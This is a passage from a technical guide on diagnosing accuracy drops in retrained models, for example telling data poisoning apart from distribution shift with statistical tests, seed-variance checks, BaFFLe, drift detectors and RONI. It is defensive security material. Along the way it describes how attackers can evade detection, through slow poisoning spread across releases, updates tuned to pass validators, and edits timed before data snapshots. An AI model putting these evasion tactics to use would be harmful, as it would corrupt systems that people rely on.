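Subsets with too few disagreements to pass at all don't need to count as tests. With b + c disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^(b + c). If only 40 of the 200 subsets have 11 or more disagreements, none of the other 160 can reach 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the investigator can use that threshold instead. This is legitimate because the investigator can't tell from the total number of disagreements which model did better.

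The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows some false alarms, limiting only their average share among the flagged subsets. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains this limit and applies the procedure to groups that a model may treat unfairly. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the first k subsets. Suppose the four smallest of 200 p-values are 0.00004, 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and the rest are well above their limits. The limits for these four are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so the procedure flags three subsets, while Bonferroni flags one. The procedure suits a first search, where a false alarm leads only to some extra labelling. It would still not flag a subset with a p-value of 0.035 unless about 140 of the 200 subsets had p-values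 at least that small.

Both methods ignore the overlap between subsets, which can make Bonferroni needlessly strict. A randomisation test accounts for this overlap. For each item on which the models disagree, the investigator tosses a coin to decide whether to swap their results, then recalculates every subset's p-value and records the smallest. After several thousand repetitions, the investigator sets the new threshold at the value below which only 5% of the recorded minimums fall. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a related resampling method to put limits on performance differences in all groups at once, even when there are infinitely many groups.

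### Why the worst subset looks worse than it is

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 200 separate subsets, both before and after retraining. Each time, a team tests the model on an independent sample of 100 items from each subset. The standard error of each before-and-after difference is 4.2 points, so the worst subset will show a drop of about 12 points on average from chance alone.

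The same selection exaggerates real drops. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, describe this "winner's curse" in clinical trials, where researchers look for a group of patients whom a treatment harms. When a group is chosen for its extreme estimate, that estimate tends to be too extreme, and an ordinary confidence interval for it contains the truth less often than it should. The number of possible groups grows quickly, and cutting just two patient measurements at four points each gives up to 136.

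*Valuing Winners* (2026) simulates experiments that pick the best option. It finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the leading options are nearly tied, and small when there is a clear winner. A 54-point drop on invoices therefore needs little correction when no other subset dropped more than 10 points, but a 12-point drop that is only slightly larger than several others could be mostly noise.

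León and Anderson correct the bias by repeatedly perturbing the data, reselecting the worst group each time and subtracting the average exaggeration. Their main method assumes a list of groups drawn up without looking at the outcomes. A slice-discovery program builds its groups from the model's errors, so it has no such list and no simple count of subsets for a Bonferroni correction.

Scoring both models on newly collected and labelled items, as described earlier, avoids these difficulties if the investigator defines the subset before collecting them and runs McNemar's test only once. Chance errors on the new items can't have affected the choice of subset, so the ordinary 0.05 threshold applies and the new estimate of the drop doesn't have the selection bias. If the investigator tests five subsets this way, the threshold for each is 0.05/5, or 0.01.

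Splitting the original items into halves after the search is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. León and Anderson accept a group only if the effect appears in both halves in most random splits, and they show that this is approximately the same as applying a stricter threshold to the whole group. A team that can't collect more items should divide its trusted set before searching and keep one part for confirmation.

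### How many items a subset needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real drop of a given size. For independent samples, the number of items needed in each is approximately

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This is Miller's sample-size formula, applied to answers that are either right or wrong. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, while z_α/2 is 1.96 at the 0.05 threshold and 3.66 at 0.00025. The table gives the number of items in each sample.

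| Fall in accuracy | One subset, threshold 0.05 | 200 subsets, threshold 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 1,765 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 508 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 153 |
| 90% to 60% | 29 | 75 |

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 items in each sample, or about 510 after correcting for testing 200 subsets. With 100 items in each, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more, or about 25 after the correction. A non-significant result on a small subset is therefore weak evidence that accuracy held.

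Scoring both models on the same items reduces the number of items needed. If 12% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by ten points, but about 100 items are enough at the 0.05 threshold and about 265 at the corrected threshold. The exact test needs slightly more.

By these figures, confirming a suspected drop on fresh items takes fewer labels than enlarging the whole trusted set. Giving each of 200 non-overlapping subsets 265 items would require 53,000 labels. A smaller search can use a lenient threshold to pick out a few candidates, each of which then needs only a hundred or so new labels.

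### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test shows whether two particular models differ in accuracy, but the difference may come from the random seed instead of the training data. The seed controls random choices such as the order of the training examples and often the model's starting weights. Adding evaluation items doesn't help, because even a small difference caused by the seed will be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

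Overall accuracy can hide this variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Picard in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over 50 seeds. Accuracy on subsets can vary far more. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a language model to teach and then tests its students. Over three seeds, the students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points overall and between 0.6 and 5.6 points on seven subsets of the test. Some of that range is due to chance, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

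In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded speech, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the word error rate, which measures transcription mistakes, varied by 0.04 points between runs. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the original collection did worst there.

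In a third collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate. That rate ranged over 4.68 points across the six runs, while the 95% sampling interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. As standard deviations, these are roughly 1.8 points from training and 0.45 from sampling, so error bars based on sampling alone would miss most of the uncertainty. Ginjala and colleagues also enlarged a set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The sampling interval for their measure of inequality between accents became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

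These results come from one family of speech models, so a team has to measure the variation in its own system. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses retraining with a new seed as the control, because it shows how much scores move when nothing else changes. In that project, training variance was about twice the sampling variance.

The investigator repeats the earlier experiment of retraining on the older data, this time with k different seeds, and scores each model on the suspect subset. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of those accuracies, and a the suspect model's accuracy. The drop in units of ordinary variation is

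t = (m − a) / (s√(1 + 1/k))

Suppose five runs get 98%, 94%, 94%, 92% and 92% of the invoices right, so m is 94% and s is 2.4 points. With five runs, a drop is significant at the 0.05 level if t exceeds 2.78, which here requires a drop of more than 7.4 points. A fall to 88% is only 6 points and could be due to an unlucky seed, though that would not be a plausible explanation for a fall to 40%.

Retraining several times on the new data also helps, since a drop caused by the data should recur in most runs. If every run on the new data does worse than every run on the old data, the two-sided p-value is 0.10 with three runs on each, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. This comparison therefore needs at least four runs on each to reach significance at the 0.05 level. When full retraining is too expensive, the team can fine-tune from a shared earlier copy of the model, but this may understate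 the variation between runs because they all start from the same weights.

### BaFFLe: comparing a model with its own history

A system that updates its model frequently already has a record of how much the model normally varies from one update to the next. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses such a record to detect poisoning in federated learning, where many participants (clients) train a shared model on their own private data and a server combines their updates. One malicious client can plant a backdoor by sending a poisoned update.

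After each round, the server sends the updated model and a set of recently accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client then:

1. scores the models on its own labelled data and calculates, for each class, the share of all items that belong to the class and are misclassified, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to it;
2. records how these error rates changed between each model and the next, which gives 20 numbers per update for a task with ten classes;
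3. uses a measure called the local outlier factor to check whether the latest set of changes is unusually far from earlier ones;
4. votes to reject the update if its outlier factor is above the average for recent accepted updates.

If enough clients vote to reject the update (five by default), the server discards it and returns to the previous model.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. In the CIFAR-10 attack, the model learned to classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the validating clients had such pictures, so detection relied on the attack's side effects on error rates for ordinary images. The FEMNIST attack made the model misclassify a whole class. The table shows error rates when only clients voted and the server held the largest share of data tested, 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for FEMNIST.

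| Earlier updates compared | CIFAR-10, clean updates rejected | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, clean updates rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The results depend heavily on the length of the history, and the researchers chose a length of 20 after seeing the results. Each miss rate is based on at most 15 attacks, three in each of five runs. Zero misses in 15 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 20%. Combining the clients' views clearly helped on CIFAR-10. With a history of 20, the server alone rejected 11% to 19% of clean updates, compared with 2% to 3% for the clients. At 2%, the clients would still reject about 20 updates in every 1,000 clean rounds.

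BaFFLe assumes that most of the clients chosen in each round are honest. In practice it tolerates fewer malicious clients than this implies, because some honest clients have too little relevant data to notice an attack. Andreina and colleagues estimate that it can tolerate about three malicious voters in ten. The method also needs a fairly stable model, since error rates change sharply early in training even without an attack. It treats the accepted models as clean, although two attacks made before the researchers switched the defence on faded quickly and did little harm.

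They also tested an attacker who knew the method and adjusted each update until it passed on the attacker's own data. Clients and server voting together still caught every such attack on CIFAR-10, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits. The attacker couldn't see the clients' private data, so couldn't tune the update to pass on it.

A team that trains centrally can use the same idea by comparing the latest change in each class's error with the changes between its last 20 releases, all scored on the same frozen trusted set. Those earlier changes include the effects of legitimate updates to data and code, so they show how much releases normally differ, whereas retraining with different seeds measures only the randomness of training. The team should track the smaller subsets it cares about in the same way. Slow poisoning could escape notice if each release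 changed only a little, because the earlier poisoned changes would be counted as normal variation. The team would see the accumulated drop if it also compared every release with one fixed, trusted model.

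## Separating poisoning from distribution shift

Once tests have ruled out chance, a drop in accuracy may come from the new training data or from a change in the inputs the model receives. To tell these apart, a team can score its old and new models on both the frozen part of the trusted set and the current part, which holds recent items. The earlier comparison of January and March emails used three of these four scores. It left out the old model's score on the new emails, which shows whether the task itself has become harder.

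### Two models on two trusted sets

The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for four situations.

| Situation | Old model, frozen | Old model, current | New model, frozen | New model, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the world | 92 | 84 | 91 | 90 |
| Damaged training data | 92 | 91.5 | 85 | 84.5 |
| New right answers, learned in retraining | 92 | 84 | 85 | 91 |
| Shift and damage together | 92 | 84 | 85 | 78 |

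In a case of distribution shift without poisoning, the old model lost eight points of accuracy on recent items. The new training data can't have caused that loss, because the old model was never trained on them. Retraining recovered six of the eight points and lowered accuracy on the frozen items by one point.

If the training data is damaged, the old model scores about the same on old and recent items, so the recent items are no harder. The new model scores seven points lower on both, which means something went wrong in the retraining. These scores can't distinguish poisoning from accidental labelling errors. They also can't rule out a bug in the training code, so the team still needs to retrain on the old snapshot with the current code.

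If the right answers have changed, the new model again scores 85% on the frozen part, and a team that looked only there would suspect poisoning in this case too. But the new model scores seven points higher than the old one on current items. Suppose the company began counting newsletters as spam in February. The frozen labels still follow the January rule, so the new filter is marked wrong when it correctly applies the February rule. The team can check this by relabelling a copy of the frozen items under the current rule. The new model should then score about 91% on them, and the old model should fall to about 84%.

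Harmless forgetting can produce similar numbers. If the team trains only on the last six months of email and one kind of email has disappeared in that time, the new model may do badly on old examples of it. In that case, relabelling would not raise the model's score, and its new errors would be mostly on that kind of email.

In the last row, accuracy falls by 14 points from the old model on frozen items to the new model on current ones. Retraining appears to have lowered accuracy on current items by six points, but this probably understates the damage, because clean retraining in the first row raised it from 84% to 90%. If clean retraining would have given the same gain here, the damaged records lowered accuracy by 12 points. A team can measure their effect by retraining on the recent data without the suspect batch.

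These comparisons depend on who labelled the current items. If the team took the items and their labels from the same poisoned supply as the new training data, the old model scores lower because it disagrees with the false labels, and the new model scores higher because it repeats them. The four scores could then be 92, 84, 85 and 91, the same as if the right answers had changed. Consistent false labels look like a new labelling rule, so the team has to confirm the rule outside the data, for example in a dated instruction to the labellers.

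The team should repeat the comparison on any suspect subset. McNemar's test is suitable for comparing the two models on the same items, but comparing one model's scores on the frozen and current parts requires the standard error for independent samples. With 1,000 items in each part, the standard error of the gap between 92% and 84% is 1.4 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain that eight-point gap, though it could easily explain a gap of half a point.

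### When there is no old model

Many teams overwrite the old model when they deploy a new one. The best replacement for the overwritten model is one retrained on the older snapshot of the data. If there is no snapshot but the records are dated, the team can train on those from before the suspect period, provided nobody could have altered or backdated them.

If the old filter's logged decisions on last year's mail are still on the server, people can also label a sample of that mail and estimate how accurate the filter was. The logs can't show how accurate it would have been on current mail.

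Failing that, the team can train a small model on half of the frozen items, then score it on the other half and on the current items. If it gets 80% on both, recent items are probably not much harder, though this doesn't show whether the production model's 85% is lower than before. But if the small model scores 88%, it has outperformed the production model with far fewer training examples, which is a good reason to suspect the production model's training data or code.

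### Tests for changed inputs

Scoring the model on current items requires new labels, which take time to collect. Several tests for distribution shift need only the inputs, so a team can run them on the day of the alarm.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the length of an email, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the shares of old and new emails up to each length and finds the largest gap. With n emails in each sample, the gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds roughly 1.36√(2/n), which is 0.061 for 1,000 emails. A team that tests 50 features this way has to correct for the number of tests. Testing features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. For example, foreign senders and attachments may each be as common as before but now occur together.

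To compare all the features at once, the team marks each input as old or new, trains a classifier to tell which is which, and scores it on held-out inputs. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random new input above a random old one. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. The features the classifier relies on suggest what changed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained such a classifier to separate census records of people aged 25 or under from records of the general population, and it relied most on age.

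The AUROC needs a baseline. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, reports a value of 0.644 for two simulated samples whose inputs had identical distributions by design, and describes it as close to uninformative. On held-out inputs the value should have been about 0.5, but scoring a classifier on the records it learned from can inflate it. With real data, 0.644 could easily have led a team to look for a shift that didn't exist. The team can shuffle the old and new marks, retrain the classifier and repeat this a few hundred times to find out what AUROC values chance alone produces.

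If only the mix of classes has changed, the team can estimate the new mix without labels. Lipton and colleagues' estimator relies on a fixed model flagging the same share of each class as before. Suppose the old filter flags 87% of spam and 3% of legitimate mail. On a frozen part that is half spam, its accuracy is 92%. It now flags 66% of incoming mail. If π is the share of spam in that mail, then

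0.87π + 0.03(1 − π) = 0.66

so π is 0.75. The filter's accuracy should therefore be 0.75 × 87% + 0.25 × 97% = 89.5%. If it scores 84% on the current part, label shift doesn't explain the other 5.5 points. No mix of the two classes could bring this filter below 87%.

### Why a negative test doesn't prove poisoning

Suppose all these tests find nothing. A team might conclude that poisoning is the only explanation left, but the tests can miss real shifts.

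One reason is that they are weak on small subsets. A change that affects 1% of emails can move the shares compared in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by at most 0.01, so the team would need about 37,000 emails in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant. If the changed emails were unlike any old ones, a classifier that recognised all of them would still have an AUROC of only 0.505. Korycki and Krawczyk similarly warn that software monitoring data streams may miss changes that are small or confined to one region of the data.

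The tests also can't detect changed labels, because they use only the inputs. If the company started labeling newsletters as spam overnight, every test would come out negative.

A positive result also doesn't rule out bad training data. In the last row of the table, the world had shifted and the training data were also bad. Comparing three datasets instead of two helps: last year's training inputs, this year's training inputs, and current inputs that the team collected by a separate route. If this year's training inputs differ from both of the others, and those two resemble each other, the change probably happened in the data supply. Such a change could still have a cause other than poisoning, since a supplier may have deliberately gathered extra examples of a rare class.

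### Dividing a drop between inputs and right answers

Once a team knows that the old model has lost accuracy on current data, it can ask how much of the loss comes from different inputs and how much from different right answers. The difficulty is that right answers are comparable only on inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky therefore define a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data, its weight in S is proportional to

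p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x in the old data and R_Q(x) its error rate on the same input in the new data. Writing E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the rise in error is the sum of three parts:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of meeting more of the familiar inputs that were already hard;
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of a change in P(Y|X), the right answers for given inputs;
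- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in the old data.

The team can avoid estimating p and q directly by training the classifier described above on equal numbers of old and new records, then weighting each old record by its predicted probability of being new and each new record by its predicted probability of being old.

For example, suppose emails with attachments make up 20% of the frozen part and 50% of the current part. The old filter misclassifies 5% of plain emails in both. Its error on emails with attachments is 20% in the frozen part and 27% in the current part, because the company has changed its mind about some of them. Overall error is then 8% and 16%, matching the old model's 92% and 84% accuracy in the table. About 32% of emails in the shared distribution have attachments. Error rises by 1.8 points from the frozen part to the shared distribution,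 by 2.2 points when the current answers replace the old ones, and by 4.0 points from the shared distribution to the current part. Different inputs therefore account for 5.8 of the eight lost points, and different answers for the other 2.2.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on three models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. One was trained on data from West Virginia, without information about education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The other two were trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. The entries are percentage points of added error.

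| Training data | More hard familiar inputs | Changed P(Y\|X) | Inputs rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, scored on Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the Maryland case, the standard error of the middle figure is about one point, and the other two figures are within about two standard errors of zero. The cause was missing information about education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people who looked identical to the model had different chances of having a job in each state. A model trained in West Virginia with education included reached 70% in Maryland. A large change in P(Y|X) is therefore not evidence that someone tampered with labels, because a variable missing from the data can also cause it.

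The method assumes a fixed model, but an investigator could still use it to look for false labels by holding the new model fixed and comparing pooled validation data with the trusted set. If the pooled data contain false labels, the same kinds of input have different labels in the two sets, and most of the gap should appear in the P(Y|X) part. Cai and colleagues did not test this use. It would fail if an attacker had altered every input so much that the two datasets had no inputs in common, because the decomposition is then invalid.

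### Attribution with a causal graph

The decomposition above has only two kinds of cause, but *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a drop in performance among as many as the investigator can name. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph splits the data into separate mechanisms, such as the distribution of patients' ages and the distribution of vital signs at a given age. The method then estimates the model's performance with each combination of old and new mechanisms, and attributes to each mechanism the average effect of changing it, taken over all the orders in which the mechanisms could have changed. This average is called the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

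The attachment example has two mechanisms, so there are only two orders to average over. Changing the mix of emails adds 4.5 points of error if it happens first and 6.6 if it happens after the answers change, for an average of 5.55. Changing the answers adds 1.4 points if it happens first and 3.5 if it happens second, for an average of 2.45. The averages again total eight points, but the split is slightly different from the earlier one.

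The result depends on the graph. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a constant. In one world X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other Y causes X and the average of Y makes the same move. The squared error rises by the same amount in both:

(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

The correct attribution assigns the whole rise to X under one causal direction and to Y under the other. Observational data generally can't show which direction is real, so the investigator has to know it beforehand. Given the wrong causal graph, the method split the attribution between two mechanisms, although in some of those cases only one had changed. A spam investigator also has to choose a direction, since one could say that a sender decides to send spam and then writes the email, or that a reader sees the email and then decides that it is spam.

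They also applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from Midwestern hospitals and used on Southern ones. To create a known shift, they reduced the number of older patients in the Midwestern data. The Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the gap by 36.6%. The Southern sample had only 250 patients, so these figures are rough.

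A team could apply the same averaging to the four scores from two models and two trusted sets, treating the model and the data as the two causes, but it should keep all four scores because the average can hide the pattern that identifies the cause. When shift and damage occur together, averaging reasonably attributes 6.5 of the 14 lost points to the model and 7.5 to the data. But when the right answers have changed, the new model is seven points worse on frozen items and seven points better on current ones, so its average effect is zero.

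### A procedure from credit risk

Wang, who validates models at a bank, arranges similar methods into a fixed sequence. The models score borrowers, and banks often monitor them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, here the largest gap between the score distributions of borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. A large gap means that the model separates the two groups well. If the statistic falls, the procedure has four steps:

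1. Resample the data to get a confidence interval for the percentage fall, and continue only if the whole interval is worse than a set threshold, such as −20%.
2. Set aside products that the bank sold in only one of the two periods, reweight the old data to match the current mix of the remaining products, and stop if the fall no longer breaches the threshold.
3. Reweight the old data again to match the current inputs, using a classifier that separates old from new, and stop if this explains the fall.
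4. Treat what remains as deterioration of the model and review it.

In one simulation, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and the statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, so the change in inputs explained the fall and the procedure stopped. In another, the inputs stayed the same but the model's scores separated the groups less well, and the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, so inputs explained none of the fall and the procedure continued to its last step.

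The order is sensible because the explanations that are easiest to check come first. But Wang tested the procedure only on simulated data and doesn't divide the remainder any further. If the bank retrained its model between the two periods, the remainder would combine the effects of poisoned data, honest label errors, software faults and changes in the right answers. The thresholds also allow some damage to go undetected. Poisoning that halves accuracy on 1% of borrowers would rarely get past the first step, and a genuine shift could explain enough of a fall to stop the procedure while smaller damage remained. A team looking for poisoning should therefore score the old and new models on the frozen set whatever these steps find.

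### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

Six American, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies offer a simpler rule in their guidance on protecting AI data: gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025). They reason that drift usually begins with small losses of performance that grow if nobody updates the model, whereas attackers often want a large effect quickly.

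How strongly an abrupt drop suggests an attack also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a team investigates 200 innocent drops in accuracy for every attack. Even if 90% of attacks are abrupt and only 10% of innocent drops are, the team will see about 20 innocent abrupt drops for each abrupt attack. An abrupt drop then has roughly a 4% chance of being an attack, up from about 0.5% before considering the timing, but an innocent cause is still far more likely.

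The guidance itself lists abrupt changes among the causes of drift. In one of its examples, a data pipeline switches from miles to kilometres. A ten-mile journey then arrives as 16.1, and a model trained on miles can get much worse overnight. Another is a corporate merger, which changes who needs access to which files and can make ordinary behaviour look like a security threat. Korycki and Krawczyk add a sensor that suddenly breaks, and treat sudden drift as a standard category alongside gradual drift.

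Poison can also build up slowly. If each of 12 monthly releases loses 0.6 points, accuracy falls from 92% to 84.8% over a year, and the chart looks like ordinary drift. Scoring on the frozen set corrects the timing rule in both cases. After a switch to kilometres, the old model still scores 92% on frozen items and does badly only on current ones. After a year of slow poisoning, the first model still scores 92% on frozen items, but the latest scores 84.8%.

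The date of a drop may also depend more on the training schedule than on the cause. The agencies describe attackers who edit Wikipedia pages shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the false text before other editors can correct it. The edit takes minutes, but no model changes until a developer trains on that snapshot, perhaps months later. If a team retrains once a year, small amounts of poison collected over that year will cause an abrupt drop.

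### Poison in data streams

Timing is even less reliable in systems that learn from a continuous stream. Many of these systems use a drift detector, which usually tracks the model's recent errors or the statistics of recent data. When a change seems to be starting, the detector issues a warning and the system begins to store recent records. If the change continues, the system replaces the model with one trained on those records. A detector can mistake a coherent batch of false records for a real change, so an attacker can trigger retraining on the false records. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that false records can also slow or cancel the model's adaptation to a real change already under way.

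According to Korycki and Krawczyk, scattered false records don't set off a false alarm, but they can still hinder adaptation to a real change. They may be harder to notice than a large number arriving at once, especially if they come from several sources. Under the agencies' rule, the lack of an abrupt change would count as evidence of natural drift in this case.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing detectors on 12 streams of one million to 9.6 million records, all with the same kind of classifier. They gave between 5% and 25% of the records a random wrong label. With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell but was still acceptable. At higher rates, the existing detectors no longer updated the classifier at the right moments, and in many cases its accuracy approached that of random guessing. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector learns to reconstruct recent records, checks for a trend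 in the reconstruction errors and gives less weight to records that look corrupted. With this detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even with 25% of labels flipped.

Part of the fall may come from the scoring, if the researchers counted right answers on mislabelled records as errors. Their approach also assumes that attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the stream, while a real change becomes increasingly common. This suggests checking whether the new pattern persists and appears in data from other sources. An attacker who keeps sending false records could make the pattern persist, so its appearance in other sources is better evidence of a real change.

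### Retrained security classifiers

Classifiers that detect malware or network intrusions need frequent retraining because both attackers and ordinary software change. Teams often choose the records for retraining by how unfamiliar they look, and poisoned records can look unfamiliar too. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues warn in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that a drift detector may pass poisoned records on as new data, and the team then poisons its own model by retraining on them. A few poisoned records can also go unnoticed among many that really have drifted. Detectors that rely on error rates may miss poisoned records because an attacker can make ones that the current model still classifies correctly.

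Yudin and colleagues propose a test of individual records for models that already contain a backdoor. The test adds random noise of increasing strength to a record and measures how much the model's raw "malware" score changes, as a percentage of the score without noise. They expect the score to change most for records that contain the trigger, because noise can break the trigger and flip the model's answer. They expect a smaller change for drifted records and the smallest for familiar ones. In preliminary results on network traffic and Android apps, poisoned and drifted records differed strongly.

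The team has to tune the noise so that it is strong enough to disturb the trigger but weak enough to leave other records recognisable. A percentage change can also mislead when the original score is close to zero, because a tiny change then looks large. The test is designed to detect triggers, so it offers no obvious help with poisoning that only mislabels a natural group of inputs.

The size of a drop in accuracy is also a poor guide to the amount of poison. Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that adding more poison sometimes made an attack less successful against a retrained malware classifier and its drift detector.

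### Linking a drop to a retraining or a data batch

Timing is most useful for identifying which change to the system came just before a drop. A deployed model that doesn't keep learning stays the same between releases, so newly poisoned training data can't explain a fall in accuracy during that time. The places to look are the inputs, the evaluation labels and the software around the model. If accuracy on the frozen set falls at a release, the cause is something that went into that release.

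Suppose five successive releases score 92.0%, 91.8%, 92.1%, 85.2% and 85.0% on the frozen set. The team should investigate the fourth, where accuracy fell. They can list the data batches, code changes and labelling instructions introduced in that release, a much shorter list than everything that changed during the year. The date a batch entered training matters more than the date its records were created, because old records can arrive in a new batch.

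If a system updates itself daily and the team has kept 1,000 daily copies of the model, the team can find the day accuracy dropped in about ten steps by scoring the middle copy, keeping the half in which the drop occurred, and repeating. This works if accuracy fell once and stayed down. If accuracy declined gradually, the search finds only the day it crossed whatever level the team chose.

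## Tracing the drop to training records

Once investigators know when accuracy dropped, they can list everything that entered training just before. To test whether a batch of data on that list caused the drop, they retrain the model without that batch and check whether accuracy recovers. Other methods can narrow the search to single records, but most only estimate the result of retraining, so their findings need to be confirmed the same way.

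### Retraining without the suspect batch

Suppose the release that damaged the spam filter included a batch of 400 emails from one supplier, out of 8,000 training emails. The team:

1. retrains on all 8,000 emails, to confirm that the drop recurs;
2. retrains without the suspect batch;
3. retrains without 400 emails drawn at random from the other 7,600;
4. scores every model on the invoices in the trusted set.

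The team keeps the code and settings the same and repeats each run with several seeds. Suppose the average accuracy on invoices is 40% with all the data, 93% without the batch, and 41% without 400 randomly chosen emails. The random deletion is the control, because deleting any 400 emails leaves the filter with less data and changes the order of training. Here those effects change accuracy by only about one percentage point, so they can't explain the rise to 93%.

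A random draw isn't always a fair control. If the batch contains half of all the invoices, deleting it also removes many of the clean examples the filter learns from, so the control deletion should include as many invoices as the batch does.

Accuracy may also fail to return even though the batch caused the drop, because the batch held most of the correct examples of invoices as well as the false ones. The team can check this by relabelling the batch without seeing the original labels, then retraining on the corrected version. If accuracy returns, the wrong labels caused the drop, and the team can keep the data. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the inputs, or the drop may have another cause.

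This test can also miss poison that arrived in two batches. Suppose batches A and B each contain enough false invoices to damage the filter. Deleting either one leaves accuracy at 40% because the other is still there. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) uses a method from research on causes: it treats the inclusion of a data source like a medical treatment and measures its average effect in randomised experiments. Suppose the team tosses a coin to decide whether to include each batch in a training run. Invoice accuracy is 40% whenever A is in. When A is out, accuracy is 40% in the half of runs that include B and 94% in the rest, for an average of 67%. The average effect of A is therefore −27 points, and so is that of B. This method requires many training runs.

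If only one batch caused the drop, repeatedly halving the list of suspects takes fewer training runs. With 64 suspect batches, the team retrains once without the first 32 and once without the other 32, then repeats the process on whichever half restored accuracy when removed. This takes six rounds, or 12 runs, plus any repeats with different seeds. The two runs in each round serve as controls for each other. If neither deletion restores accuracy, more than one batch is probably involved.

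### Reject on Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed an early method for judging single records, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in 2008. They designed it for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. For each suspect record z, RONI:

1. draws a small training set T and a validation set V from trusted data;
2. trains one model on T and another on T plus z;
3. counts how many more mistakes the second model makes on V;
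4. averages this count over several draws of T and V, and rejects z if the average is above a threshold.

According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), the threshold comes from the average negative impact of the records in the training set.

In Nelson and colleagues' tests, RONI flagged every email from a dictionary attack and no others. In this attack, a spam email contains so many ordinary words that a filter trained on it gives legitimate mail higher spam scores. RONI couldn't pick out emails meant to block one particular future message, because they had little effect on how the filter classified other mail.

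*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) says that RONI succeeded early on because one email can contain the whole dictionary, and that it is unsuitable where each record has a small impact. In the paper's experiments on models that predict numbers, RONI sometimes produced a worse model than no defence.

A record can have no impact alone and still do damage when combined with others. Suppose a model gives every invoice the most common label among its training invoices, 60 of which have the correct label. Adding 61 with a false label reverses its answer for all invoices. But if RONI adds any one of the 61 to the 60 correct ones, the answer stays the same, so the measured impact is zero.

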